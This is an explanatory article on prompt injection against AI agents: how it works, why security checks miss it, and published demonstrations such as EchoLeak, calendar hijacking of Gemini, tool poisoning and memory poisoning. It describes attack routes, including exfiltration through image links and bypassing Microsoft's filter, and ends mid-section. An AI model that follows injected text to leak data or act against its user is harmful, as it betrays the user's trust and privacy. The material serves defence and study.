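# Prompt injection through ordinary data: how it reaches AI agents and what defends against it

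## What an AI agent reads and how prompt injection works

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input that steers the model away from what its user or developer wanted. The attack matters most for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task by repeatedly calling tools and reading the results. An agent can search a mailbox, open a web page, edit a file or make a payment. It chooses each step based on what it has read so far, and much of that text comes from people its user has never met.

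A user might ask an assistant with access to their mailbox to summarise new messages each morning. One day, an otherwise ordinary message from a stranger includes a request for the assistant to send the finished summary to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the stranger receives a summary of the user's private messages, and the user may see only a normal summary.

### The agent loop

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, divides a typical agent's work into six steps. In the mail assistant, these steps are as follows.

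1. The agent receives two texts. One is the system prompt, in which the developer sets out the agent's role, tools and rules. The other is the user's request, here for a summary of the new messages.
2. Some agents then search a store of reference documents and add what they find. The mail assistant might pull up notes on the user's current projects, so that it can tell which messages are urgent.
3. Many models next write out some reasoning about how to proceed. Some agents skip this step.
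4. The model writes a tool call, which is a request to a program to do something. It gives the name of the tool and the details the tool needs. The first call here would ask for all unread messages.
5. Ordinary software carries out the call. The model only produces text; a separate program opens the mailbox.
6. The result goes back to the model, and the loop returns to step 2.

By the second pass, the model's input includes the full text of every new message, including the stranger's. Normally the model would then write the summary and stop. If the stranger's passage works as intended, the model instead writes another tool call, to the program that sends mail. That program cannot check whether the user asked for the call.

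All the text the model has before it when it chooses its next step is called the context. A conventional program can take in different kinds of input through separate entrances. An agent, as Wang and colleagues point out, keeps everything in a single context, with markers to show where one part ends and the next begins. The parts come from very different writers:

| Text in the context | Who writes it | Usual standing |
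|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer | Trusted |
| Request | The user | Trusted |
| Retrieved reference documents | Anyone who can add to the store | Partly trusted |
| Tool results, such as messages, web pages and files | Often anyone at all | Untrusted |

Researchers disagree about the third row. Most of the research in the survey treats reference stores as safe, but some papers assume that an attacker can plant documents in them. A reliable tool can still return untrustworthy text, as in the last row, where the mail program returns the stranger's message exactly as the stranger wrote it.

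### Direct and indirect injection

Injected text is the part of a message, file or tool result that someone wrote to steer the agent against its user's wishes. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types this text. For example, a company might build a translation service by putting a short instruction to translate before whatever a visitor enters. If a visitor enters a different instruction, the model may follow that one instead. The developer then loses control of the service, though with a translation tool the harm is rarely worse than embarrassment.

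In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the injected text in content that the agent reads while working. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate with no account on the system hides a passage in a CV that asks for a favourable result, and the recruiter gets a corrupted score despite using the system normally. The mail assistant is another indirect case in which the user is harmed.

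Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025, of which 17 study direct injection and 20 study indirect injection. Thirty of the papers describe attacks meant to make the system do something other than its assigned job. Only four describe attacks primarily meant to extract secrets, but Wang and colleagues note that such attacks increasingly work by hijacking the agent's actions. In 28 of the 37 papers, the attack needs no access to the model's internal workings.

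### Where the name came from

In September 2022 Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was told to translate a text but followed instructions in the text instead. It did so even when Goodside's prompt warned that the text might contain tricks. The next day, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed calling the attack prompt injection.

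Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a long-standing attack on databases. If a website inserts a visitor's text directly into a database command, the visitor can type part of a command and get the database to run it. Developers were building prompts the same way, by joining their own instructions to other people's text. Websites can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but added in April 2023 that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with their design at the time.

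Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* describes how the company privately reported the vulnerability to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. Ten days later, a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to a "prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues named the indirect form in February 2023, in *Not what you've signed up for*. They challenged the assumption that the attacker had to be the user by showing that an outsider could remotely affect other people's systems by leaving text where a model was likely to retrieve it. They tested this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications they had built with GPT-4. In one test, web page text invisible to a human reader was enough to influence the assistant in the browser's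 sidebar.

They observed that an attacker may not need to give the mail assistant step-by-step instructions, because a capable model can work out the steps from a stated goal. They also observed that an assistant that both reads and sends email could spread the injected text to other mailboxes, like a computer worm.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce material that its safety measures are supposed to block. Willison, in the blog series *Prompt injection* (2025), calls an attack prompt injection only if it combines trusted and untrusted text in one prompt. The distinction matters to anyone buying a defence, because an injected instruction can look harmless. It might ask the agent to forward a summary, as office workers do all day. A filter that has learned to recognise jailbreaks, such as attempts to extract instructions for making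 weapons, would be unlikely to stop it.

Not everyone treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate attacks, however. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, OWASP, an industry body that ranks software risks, and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both treat jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection. A vendor that promises "prompt injection protection" may therefore mean protection against either attack or both.

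### Influence without authority

In the mail example, the developer sets the rules, the user sets the goal, and the stranger supplies some of the material. The stranger is entitled to some influence over what the summary says. If the message moves a meeting to Thursday, the summary should say so. But the stranger has no right to decide who receives the summary. Indirect prompt injection depends on an authority mismatch, in which a text has more influence over an agent than its writer is entitled to.

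Security engineers use the older term "confused deputy" for a related problem, in which someone tricks a program into using privileges that the person lacks. Here the deputy is the mail assistant, which can open a mailbox that the stranger cannot. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, arguing that developers can reduce this weakness but probably never remove it. Designers should therefore assume that a successful attacker can do whatever the agent's tools allow. *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (Willison, 2025) describes a version in which the stranger asks the assistant for the user's password-reset emails and then has it delete the evidence.

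An agent can't simply ignore every instruction it finds in a message or file, because many ordinary jobs require it to follow some of them. Wang and colleagues point to agents that must follow a configuration file or choose what to do based on what they find. A user might also tell the mail assistant to do whatever the manager's latest message asks. The user has then given the manager's text some authority, and the assistant would be wrong to disregard it. Whether an instruction is legitimate depends on what the user delegated, which nobody can determine from the instruction alone. According to the survey, existing tests mostly use tasks the user has specified in full, which makes any defence that works by shutting out content look better than it is.

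An experiment from October 2026 shows how little access an outsider needs to influence an AI agent. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues studied assistants that recommend products or services. The attacker was a provider who could write only the content attached to its own offering. It could not see the user's private information, change the assistant's permissions or alter the facts about competing options. Because it did not know who the user was, it wrote general directions to favour its option, connect it to the user's needs and offer help with the next step. The assistant then used what it knew about the user to add personal reasons for choosing that option.

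The researchers ran 144 scenarios in each of three test environments, with GPT-5 as the assistant and six models playing the user. Compared with neutral content, the injected directions raised the approval rate for the provider's option by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. The users were simulated, so these figures don't measure how often real people would agree. But the assistant did work for someone other than its user while staying within its permissions. The provider's right to publish a product description didn't entitle it to direct the customer's assistant.

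### Why there is no break-in to detect

A message between programs consists of a payload, which is the content, and an envelope, which is the structured part around it. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) lists the envelope's usual fields: the sender, the receiver, an identifying number and the type of message, such as a request or a piece of information. Two widely used standards define envelopes for agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents find each other and delegate tasks.

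A correct envelope guarantees very little about the payload. Fleming and colleagues give the example of one agent asking another to book a flight to New York next Tuesday. Every field is valid, but the receiving agent still has to guess which airport the sender means. The researchers worry about misunderstandings between honest agents, but a dishonest sender can exploit the same gap, because a program that checks only the envelope will also let a hostile payload through.

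Someone trying to get the user's messages by conventional means might steal a password, forge a login or install malware. Each of these explicit attacks breaks a rule and gives a defender something to look for, such as a login from an unfamiliar device or a program that shouldn't be on the machine.

The stranger's message, by contrast, comes from a genuine address, and the mail server delivers it properly. The assistant reads it with the user's permission, then sends the summary with a tool that the developer supplied. The threat is implicit because valid data arrives through a permitted channel, with no break-in or rule violation to detect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls inputs that are valid in form and manipulative in meaning "semantic attacks". It treats them as an addition to the older dangers, which agents still face. An intruder could also combine the two, for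 instance by stealing a colleague's password and sending injected text from the colleague's account.

An implicit attack can still leave traces. The mail assistant's log would show a summary going to an unknown address. David C advises developers to record tool calls to spot suspicious activity. But the log entry looks like any other sent message, so a person or a program has to judge whether the user wanted it sent.

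### Measuring an attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted injections that make the agent follow the injected instructions. If 12 of 100 doctored messages make the mail assistant send out a summary, the rate is 12%. Even at a rate of 1%, the agent would be poorly protected against a stranger who can keep sending messages.

How well a defence does in testing depends heavily on how the testers choose their attacks. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks, while in an adaptive test the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Willison discusses an October 2025 paper in which Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. The attack success rates originally reported for most of the defences were near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of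 the 12.

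## Why a hostile payload looks like ordinary data

Adaptive attackers keep beating published defences partly because of how a language model takes in text. A mail assistant's model receives a stranger's message in the same form as the user's request, so the form doesn't show which of the two the model should follow. Ordinary security software doesn't make that distinction either.

### One sequence of tokens

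A language model works on numbers, so software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a fixed list of numbers, called an embedding. The developer's rules, the user's request and the stranger's message all go through the same table, so the word "send" gets the same numbers whoever wrote it.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) compares the vocabulary of public collections of system prompts with that of 50,000 user messages. Between 61.5% and 82.3% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the user messages, depending on which model's tokenizer was used.

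The model therefore has to infer from the surrounding text which tokens are instructions. Delimiters, the markers between parts of the context, help somewhat, but they are only more tokens in the same sequence. If the software doesn't filter incoming text, a stranger can type a copy of a delimiter into a message. A token's position isn't enough either, because it doesn't show who wrote the token.

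Even genuine, correctly placed delimiters have less effect than their designers intended. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped copies of the same ordinary web passages in the tags for different roles, such as user and tool. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the model's internal state which tag surrounded a passage. Because the text was the same under every tag, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

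The researchers next applied the probes to 200 real conversations on four open models. They relabelled text written by users as tool output, the label that a command hidden in a web page or email would carry. The style of the text affected the models' internal state more than the label did. The probes gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text belonged to the user, and never more than 20% that it came from a tool.

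This confusion also predicted whether attacks worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file, Ye and colleagues kept the command the same and varied only the text around it. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command scored lowest on the probe's measure of resemblance to user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it scored highest. The four models they probed had 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the largest commercial models may behave differently.

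Pant and colleagues go further and offer a proof that training can't close the gap completely. Suppose someone examines one of the model's internal states and has to guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, where both are equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance, which measures how much the distribution of states produced by trusted text differs from the distribution produced by untrusted text. It runs from 0, if the two distributions are identical, to 1, if they never overlap. At a distance of 0.8, even the best possible guess about which kind of text produced a state is wrong 10% of the time. Training also has limits, because anyone can reword or re-encode a request in a practically unlimited number of ways, and a developer can train the model on only some of them. Good behaviour on those versions doesn't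 guarantee good behaviour on the others.

The proof rules out a guarantee, but it does not show that attacks usually work. In the researchers' own test, two small open models refused all five types of attack. The proof also assumes that trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping states deep inside the model, and the supporting measurements come from only one model, Llama 3.1 8B. It covers only defences inside the model, so it does not apply where a separate program decides which tool calls go ahead.

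### Measuring the separation

A model can mistake data for an instruction even when nobody is attacking it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a simulated mail client running on one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models. The model had instructions to summarise the user's emails and never to act on requests inside them. In an email about a team event, a colleague who had no idea that software would read it asked for a confirmation, and the model sent one.

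To measure this failure, the researchers treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and an unrelated extra request *x*, which they call the probe (it has nothing to do with the classifiers that Ye and colleagues trained). The separation score compares what the model does when the probe sits in the data with what it does when the probe sits in the instructions:

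sep(*g*) = average of D( *g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*) )

D measures how much the two distributions of possible answers differ. A model that joined its two inputs together would give the same answers in both cases and score zero, while one that never treated data as instructions would answer very differently and score high.

Nobody can calculate this directly, because a model has too many possible answers. Zverev and colleagues therefore chose probes with a one-word answer that would rarely appear by accident. In one case, the task is to say whether a comment about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appears in the answer, the model has carried out the probe. The practical score is the share of probes answered in the instructions that the model does not answer when they are in the data. If a model answers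 800 probes in the instructions and 600 of those same probes in the data, its score is 200 out of 800, or 25%.

The test set, called SEP, has 9,160 such cases. The researchers put the instructions in the system prompt and the data in the user's turn. They then tried to improve each model's score by searching for the best prompt wording and by fine-tuning the models whose weights they could change. The table gives the separation score for some of the nine models, and their utility, which is the share of probes the model answered when they were among the instructions.

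| Model | Plain prompt | Best prompt wording | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% / 79.2% | 89.5% / 83.2% | Not tested |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |

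With a plain prompt, even the best model carried out more than a quarter of the probes it should have treated as data. Larger and newer models did no better than smaller ones in the same family, and often did worse. Zverev and colleagues suspect that a weak model struggles to do two jobs at once, while a strong one can both classify the comment and answer the question about crows. Fine-tuning raised the average score of the seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but their average utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%.

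The plain-prompt scores are a somewhat unfair measure of the models, because developers train them to respond to requests in the user's turn. GPT-4's jump to 95.3% shows how much a clear explanation can help. That figure may be too high, though, because the researchers used GPT-4 to write much of the test set. Even with the better prompt, GPT-4 carried out hundreds of probes in the data.

Later measurements show better but still incomplete separation of instructions from data. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes training a Llama 3.1 model to rank text by its level of authority. The training improved separation about fivefold over the off-the-shelf model, but the trained versions still carried out 11.8% to 13.9% of the probes. The test also checked that the models still responded to legitimate requests,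 because a model that refused everything would otherwise appear to separate instructions from data perfectly.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the shared embedding table contributes to the problem. Several open models were altered so that each token in the data received a rotated version of its usual embedding, which marked it as data from the first step of processing. Their separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher than those of ordinary models with the same training. When the embeddings of the injected text were switched back to the instruction versions, the altered model carried out the injected requests almost twice as often. The shared table is therefore one cause of the problem. It can't be the only one, because the altered models still followed some injections. On one set of emails, tables and other text, the average attack success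 rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%.

### Older attacks that mixed data with commands

This confusion is older than prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups prompt injection with three earlier attacks.

| Attack | How data turns into a command | What fixed it |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | Input longer than the memory set aside for it overwrites neighbouring memory that controls what the program does next | Length checks, and memory that the processor refuses to run as code |
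| SQL injection | A visitor's text becomes part of a database command | Parameterised queries |
| Cross-site scripting | A visitor posts code on a website, and other visitors' browsers run it as part of the page | Output encoding, which makes browsers display the code as text, and rules on where a page's code may come from |
| Prompt injection | A stranger's text shares one sequence of tokens with the instructions | No complete fix so far |

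Engineers successfully defended against the three older attacks by changing how the system handled all input, so that data could no longer act as a command, rather than by getting better at recognizing hostile input.

SQL injection shows this most clearly. Suppose a mail program lets people search their messages by sender. A careless developer builds the database command by pasting in whatever name the person types:

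`SELECT * FROM messages WHERE sender = 'Anna'`

The database uses the quotation marks to find where the name begins and ends. This works for Anna but fails for O'Brien, because the database treats the apostrophe as the closing mark. It then tries to read "Brien" as part of the command and reports an error. An attacker deliberately enters a closing mark and follows it with their own command.

With a parameterised query, the developer writes the command with a placeholder where the name will go:

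`SELECT * FROM messages WHERE sender = ?`

The database parses this command, working out its full structure according to the grammar of SQL. The name arrives separately, after the structure is fixed, and the database compares it, apostrophe included, with the stored senders. Parsing is over by then, so nothing the person typed can become a command, and the developer doesn't need to know what an attack looks like.

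A developer could write a prompt with a fixed instruction to summarise and a placeholder for the message, and the program could keep the two apart until it calls the model. But the model needs both texts in one sequence. It has no stage at which its task is fixed before it reads the message, and it calculates each new token from everything before it, including the message.

Unlike SQL, whose grammar determines which strings are commands, English has no rule that determines whether "send the summary to the finance team" is an order, a quotation or a line from the minutes of a meeting. That depends on who is speaking to whom, and readers usually work it out from the situation.

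David C of the National Cyber Security Centre considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. A database engine executes instructions and stores or uses data, so a fix can enforce a difference that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token. Training it to prioritise instructions, or marking the data for it, adds a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. David C advises organisations to treat prompt injection as a risk that remains after every precaution. If a system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

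People first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but it peaked only around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites. Safer defaults made it rare only after about a decade of data leaks. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection.

Pant and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from buffer overflows. Those took roughly three decades to contain, and no single measure was enough. In 1998 a tool called StackGuard began placing check values in memory to detect overflows. In 2003 AMD introduced processors that could block data from running as code, and attackers responded by reusing code already in the program. Each measure still made attacks harder, and newer programming languages now prevent most such errors. By analogy, the researchers expect some mixture of redesigned models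 and outside controls to contain prompt injection.

David C and Pant and colleagues agree about the cause but disagree mainly about whether someone will eventually build a model that truly separates instructions from data. Even that separation would protect less than a parameterised query does, because a database only has to compare or store the name a person types, while the mail assistant has to understand the stranger's message and let it shape the summary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work even when the agent follows no outside instruction, for instance by supplying a false detail that ends up in a tool call.

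### Why the usual checks let the message through

The stranger's message passes through several layers of ordinary security before it can do any harm. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) explains why these layers don't stop it. Conventional services combine logins, limited permissions and fixed message formats so that only intended operations take place. These controls check where data came from and what format it has, but an attack on an agent lies in what the data means.

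Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message in transit, and modern forms also reveal whether anyone has altered it. Neither protection stops an injection sent by email, because the attacker is the sender and the injected text arrives exactly as the attacker wrote it.

Authentication establishes who sent something. Mail providers can check that a message that appears to come from a domain really left a server the domain's owner has approved. A stranger who writes from a real account under its real address passes this check. Authentication can't show that an honestly identified sender means well, and Forough and colleagues write that you can't "sign your way out" of a malicious instruction written in natural language. It does stop an attacker from posing as the user's manager, which matters a great deal if the user has told the assistant to do what the manager asks.

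Access control decides whether an account may perform an operation. Here it applies when the assistant opens the mailbox and again when it sends the summary. The user has granted both permissions because an assistant that handles mail needs them. The mail server receives a request from the user's own account to send a message to an outside address, and the permission to send doesn't depend on the reason for sending. Stricter permissions would limit the damage, but also what the assistant can do for its user.

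Schema validation checks that a message has the right parts, each of the right type. An email must have a sender, a recipient and a text body, and the stranger's email has all three. The assistant's tool call also passes, since it contains a properly formed address and text to send.

Fleming and colleagues describe the same weakness in messages between agents. In their example, companies in a supply chain exchange structured messages about stock. One field contains a condition, such as a rise in demand, and another describes in words what should happen when that condition is met. An attacker fills the second field with a normal reordering rule and adds a request to send the company's inventory list to an outsider. The message has valid syntax because every part is in the right place, and it fits the schema because the second field is supposed to contain text. The malicious part only takes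 effect when the receiving agent's model processes the words.

A tighter schema can help where the data allows it, because a field that accepts only a date or a number can't hold a sentence. But emails, customer complaints and documentation have to be free text, and agents are useful largely because they can handle it. Fleming and colleagues propose an extra protocol layer that would check the meaning of messages against shared definitions, but they acknowledge that even with this layer, the problem of finding malicious instructions in otherwise valid fields would remain unsolved.

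Malware scanners look for harmful programs by comparing files with known examples or watching what they do when they run. The stranger's message contains no program, only a few sentences of English. The software that acts on them is the assistant, which the user installed on purpose. A scanner could search for suspicious phrases instead, but David C warns against relying on lists of such phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

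Confidential computing, which Forough and colleagues survey, is a stronger technology of the same type and has the same limit. Special hardware shields a running program from the company that operates the machine and proves to outsiders which code is running. This protects the user's mail from a dishonest cloud provider, but an assistant misled by a stranger will still carry out the stranger's request, and the hardware will correctly confirm that the assistant's software is unmodified.

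Each check works as designed and remains necessary, since without them the stranger could use simpler methods.

### The confused deputy

The mail server accepts the assistant's request because the assistant is entitled to make it. This makes the assistant a confused deputy, a term the programmer Norm Hardy introduced in 1988 with a story about a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write files in a protected directory, which also held the computer's billing records. A user asked it to save some output to the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

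The compiler in Hardy's story had two sources of authority, its own permissions and the user's request. It used its permissions to carry out the request, so nobody had to break into anything. One established fix is a capability, which Narisetty and colleagues describe as an unforgeable token that identifies an object and carries the right to use it. Instead of a file name, the user would give the compiler a capability for a file they were allowed to change. A user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

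This fix depends on knowing whose request the program is carrying out. The compiler received the file name from one user through one channel, but the assistant's tool call results from everything in its context and doesn't record which sentence prompted it. If the call showed that it came from the stranger's message, the mail server could apply the stranger's permissions and refuse, but the call shows only that the assistant made it while working for the user.

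David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is processing information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the assistant would lose access to the user's private mail and to the sending tool as soon as it opened the stranger's message. The attack would fail, but so would any job that required the assistant to read a stranger's email and then act with the user's authority, such as checking the calendar and replying with a free time.

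The problem gets worse when one agent delegates to another. Forough and colleagues point out that ordinary online services pass along credentials that list exactly what the next service may do. Between agents, however, the limits of the user's request usually exist only as text in the context, which every agent along the way can misread or change. The last agent in the chain may therefore have real authority but only a second-hand account of what the user wanted.

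### Why an agent can't ignore every instruction it reads

For some jobs, the right rule is to forbid agents from following any instruction that arrives in data. A program that only summarises emails never needs to follow instructions in them, and its developer knows in advance which text is the email. Zverev and colleagues designed the rotated embeddings in *ASIDE* for this kind of case, where the software can label every token as instruction or data before the model starts.

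A model summarising a message can't simply skip the instructions in it. If a colleague asks for a confirmation by Friday, a good summary will say so. The model has to understand the request and report it without carrying it out. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that retrieved text has to influence the answer, or there would be no reason to retrieve it, so influence on the model's behaviour is not by itself a sign of an attack.

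Jobs that the user hasn't fully specified need a looser rule. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* mentions an agent that learns to use a programming interface from its documentation, and one that follows links between web pages. Both act on directions written by someone other than the user. An agent that fixes a software bug takes its goal from a ticket that a customer may have written. A user can also make a request conditional, such as asking the agent to read a supplier's reply, then place the order if the price hasn't changed or follow the supplier's new ordering procedure if it has. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and built a benchmark around them.

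In such cases the agent must find the instructions in the data and decide which to follow. An experiment in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) shows that the text may give the agent little basis for that decision. The user asks a coding agent to follow the status procedure in a project's README, the file that explains how to work with the project. The user also asks it to look at a file of passwords and other secrets, confirm that the project is set up correctly, and send a short status report to a named service.

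The researchers wrote two versions of the README, one harmless and one hostile. Both tell the agent to attach the encoded contents of a file to the report. They differ only in the phrase that names the file, which is a public status file in the harmless version and the file of secrets in the hostile one. An agent that ignored the README would fail the user in both cases. An agent that followed it would do the job properly in the first case but give away the secrets in the second, even though the user had asked it to read that file and send a report to that service.

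## Where injected text has arrived: channels and recorded cases

An outsider can leave text for an agent in many places besides a project's README. These channels differ in who can write to them, when the agent reads them, and how much of the text a person would see.

| Channel | Who can write to it | When the agent reads it | Would a person see the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | The site's operator, and often sellers or commenters | While searching or browsing | Often not, because browsers don't display every part of a page |
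| Email | Anyone who has the address | When the user asks about their mail, or on a schedule | Only if they open the message and the sender hasn't hidden the text |
| Calendar entries | Anyone who can send an invitation | When the user asks about their plans | Usually, if they read the whole entry |
| Documents and images | Whoever made or edited the file | When the user shares the file or a search finds it | Not always |
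| Code repositories and issues | Contributors and, in many public projects, anyone with an account | While working on the project | Usually, among a lot of other text |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's developer | Before it chooses a tool | Rarely, because many applications show only a summary |
| Stored memory | The agent, using what it has read | In later sessions | Only if they check the saved notes |
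| Messages from other agents | The other agent and, indirectly, anyone whose text it has read | When agents share a task | Rarely |

The evidence for these channels is uneven. Researchers have counted injected text on the public web, which anyone can scan, but outsiders can't scan private mailboxes, calendars or agents' memories. Most public evidence for those private channels comes from security researchers who attacked a product themselves and reported the flaw to its developer. Their demonstrations prove that an attack could work, but not that it has been used against a real victim.

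### EchoLeak

The best-known demonstration used email. The assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's data, including a user's mailbox, files in OneDrive and SharePoint, and Teams chats. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed that an outsider could extract this data by sending the user a single email. The flaw, EchoLeak, is catalogued as CVE-2025-32711 and has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The blog Hive Security describes it as the first "zero-click" prompt injection exploit demonstrated in a production AI system.

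The attack could expose anything that Copilot could retrieve for that user. The user had to ask Copilot a question, but didn't have to open the stranger's email or follow a link. Copilot automatically searched the mailbox for material relevant to the question, which could include that email. The injected text then made Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image in its answer. When the user's browser displayed the answer, it automatically requested the image, which sent the data out.

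Aim's researchers got past Microsoft's existing filter for injected text and its restrictions on the links and images in Copilot's answers. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, so the company fixed the flaw there in May 2025, before the disclosure, and customers had nothing to install. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a customer.

The repair closed one route out of Copilot, but an email assistant still has to read messages from strangers. In April 2026, Gavish, a member of Google's AI security team, warned in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that attacks on Google's own office assistant may also be possible without any input from the user. Gavish doesn't expect a one-time fix.

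### Calendars, files and code

In August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed that a calendar invitation could hijack Google's assistant Gemini. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar. In the demonstrations, it then operated devices in the user's home, including the lights and a boiler. The researchers had reported the problem to Google in February, and Google added defences before publication.

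An image can contain injected text that a person looking at the file may not see. Many AI services shrink large pictures before the model processes them. In August 2025 the security firm Trail of Bits made pictures that looked harmless at full size but showed readable text once shrunk. In one test, such a picture caused Google's command-line assistant to send the user's calendar data to an outside address. Trail of Bits advised developers to show users the exact image the model receives and to ask for confirmation before sensitive tool calls.

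Attackers have also aimed injected text at security software. BusinessGhana's *AI Evasion The Next Frontier of Malware Techniques* reports that the security company Check Point found a malicious program containing text meant to make AI models that inspect suspicious files classify the program as harmless. The attempt failed, but Check Point considers it the first documented case of its type.

Many public software projects on the hosting site GitHub let anyone report a problem by opening an issue. In May 2025 the security company Invariant Labs planted injected text in an issue on one user's public project and had an agent review the project's open issues. The agent also had access to the same user's private projects, and it copied information from them into a public proposal for a code change. The software connecting the agent to GitHub worked as designed, so GitHub couldn't simply patch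 it. Invariant Labs recommended limiting an agent to one project per session.

### Tool poisoning

An MCP server supplies a description of what each tool does, written by the tool's developer. The agent's software places these descriptions in the context so that the agent can use the tools. In tool poisoning, which Invariant Labs disclosed in April 2025, the developer adds injected text to a description.

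The company's demonstration used a tool that appeared only to add numbers. A coding assistant connected to it read a private access key and a configuration file on the user's computer, then passed their contents to the tool. The assistant asked the user to approve the call, but the approval window didn't show everything the call would send.

A poisoned tool description can do harm even if the agent never uses the tool, because the text is already in the agent's context. In another demonstration, one server's description changed how the agent used an email tool from a different, trustworthy server, so that it sent messages to the attacker instead of the person the user had named. A model has more reason to follow instructions in a tool description than in an email, because developers write tool descriptions to guide the model's behaviour.

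No single update could remove tool poisoning, because it wasn't a bug in one program. Invariant Labs recommended showing users the full tool descriptions, separating servers from one another, and pinning descriptions, which means rejecting any that have changed since the user approved them.

### Memory and other agents

Some agents save notes for later sessions. Injected text that gets into those notes can influence the agent long after the original page or message is gone. In September 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger used outside content to plant a false memory in ChatGPT's Mac application. From then on, the application sent the attacker a copy of the user's conversations, including new ones. OpenAI closed the route used to send the conversations out, but outside content could still create memories.

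*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes an experiment called MINJA, in which an attacker who could only send ordinary queries to an agent got malicious records into its memory in 98.2% of attempts. That figure covers only whether the records were stored, which is easier than making them change what the agent does later.

An outsider's text can spread from one agent to another through the messages they exchange. In November 2025 the security company AppOmni tested the agents in ServiceNow, a system in which companies track requests and technical problems. Text in an ordinary record could make the agent that read it recruit a more powerful agent. The second agent worked with the permissions of the user who had started the task, so it could copy or change records that the text's writer was not allowed to. ServiceNow replied that the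 system behaved as intended and clarified its documentation.

Chu lists corrupted memory, poisoned tool descriptions and compromised fellow agents as "production incidents", but describes what each attack can do rather than a particular event with a victim. Demonstrations are still much easier to find than attacks with victims. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four demonstrations by separate research teams within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included an agent's memory and Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome.

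### What is on the public web

The web is the only channel with large counts. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected text. They then reviewed the matches, because many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection.

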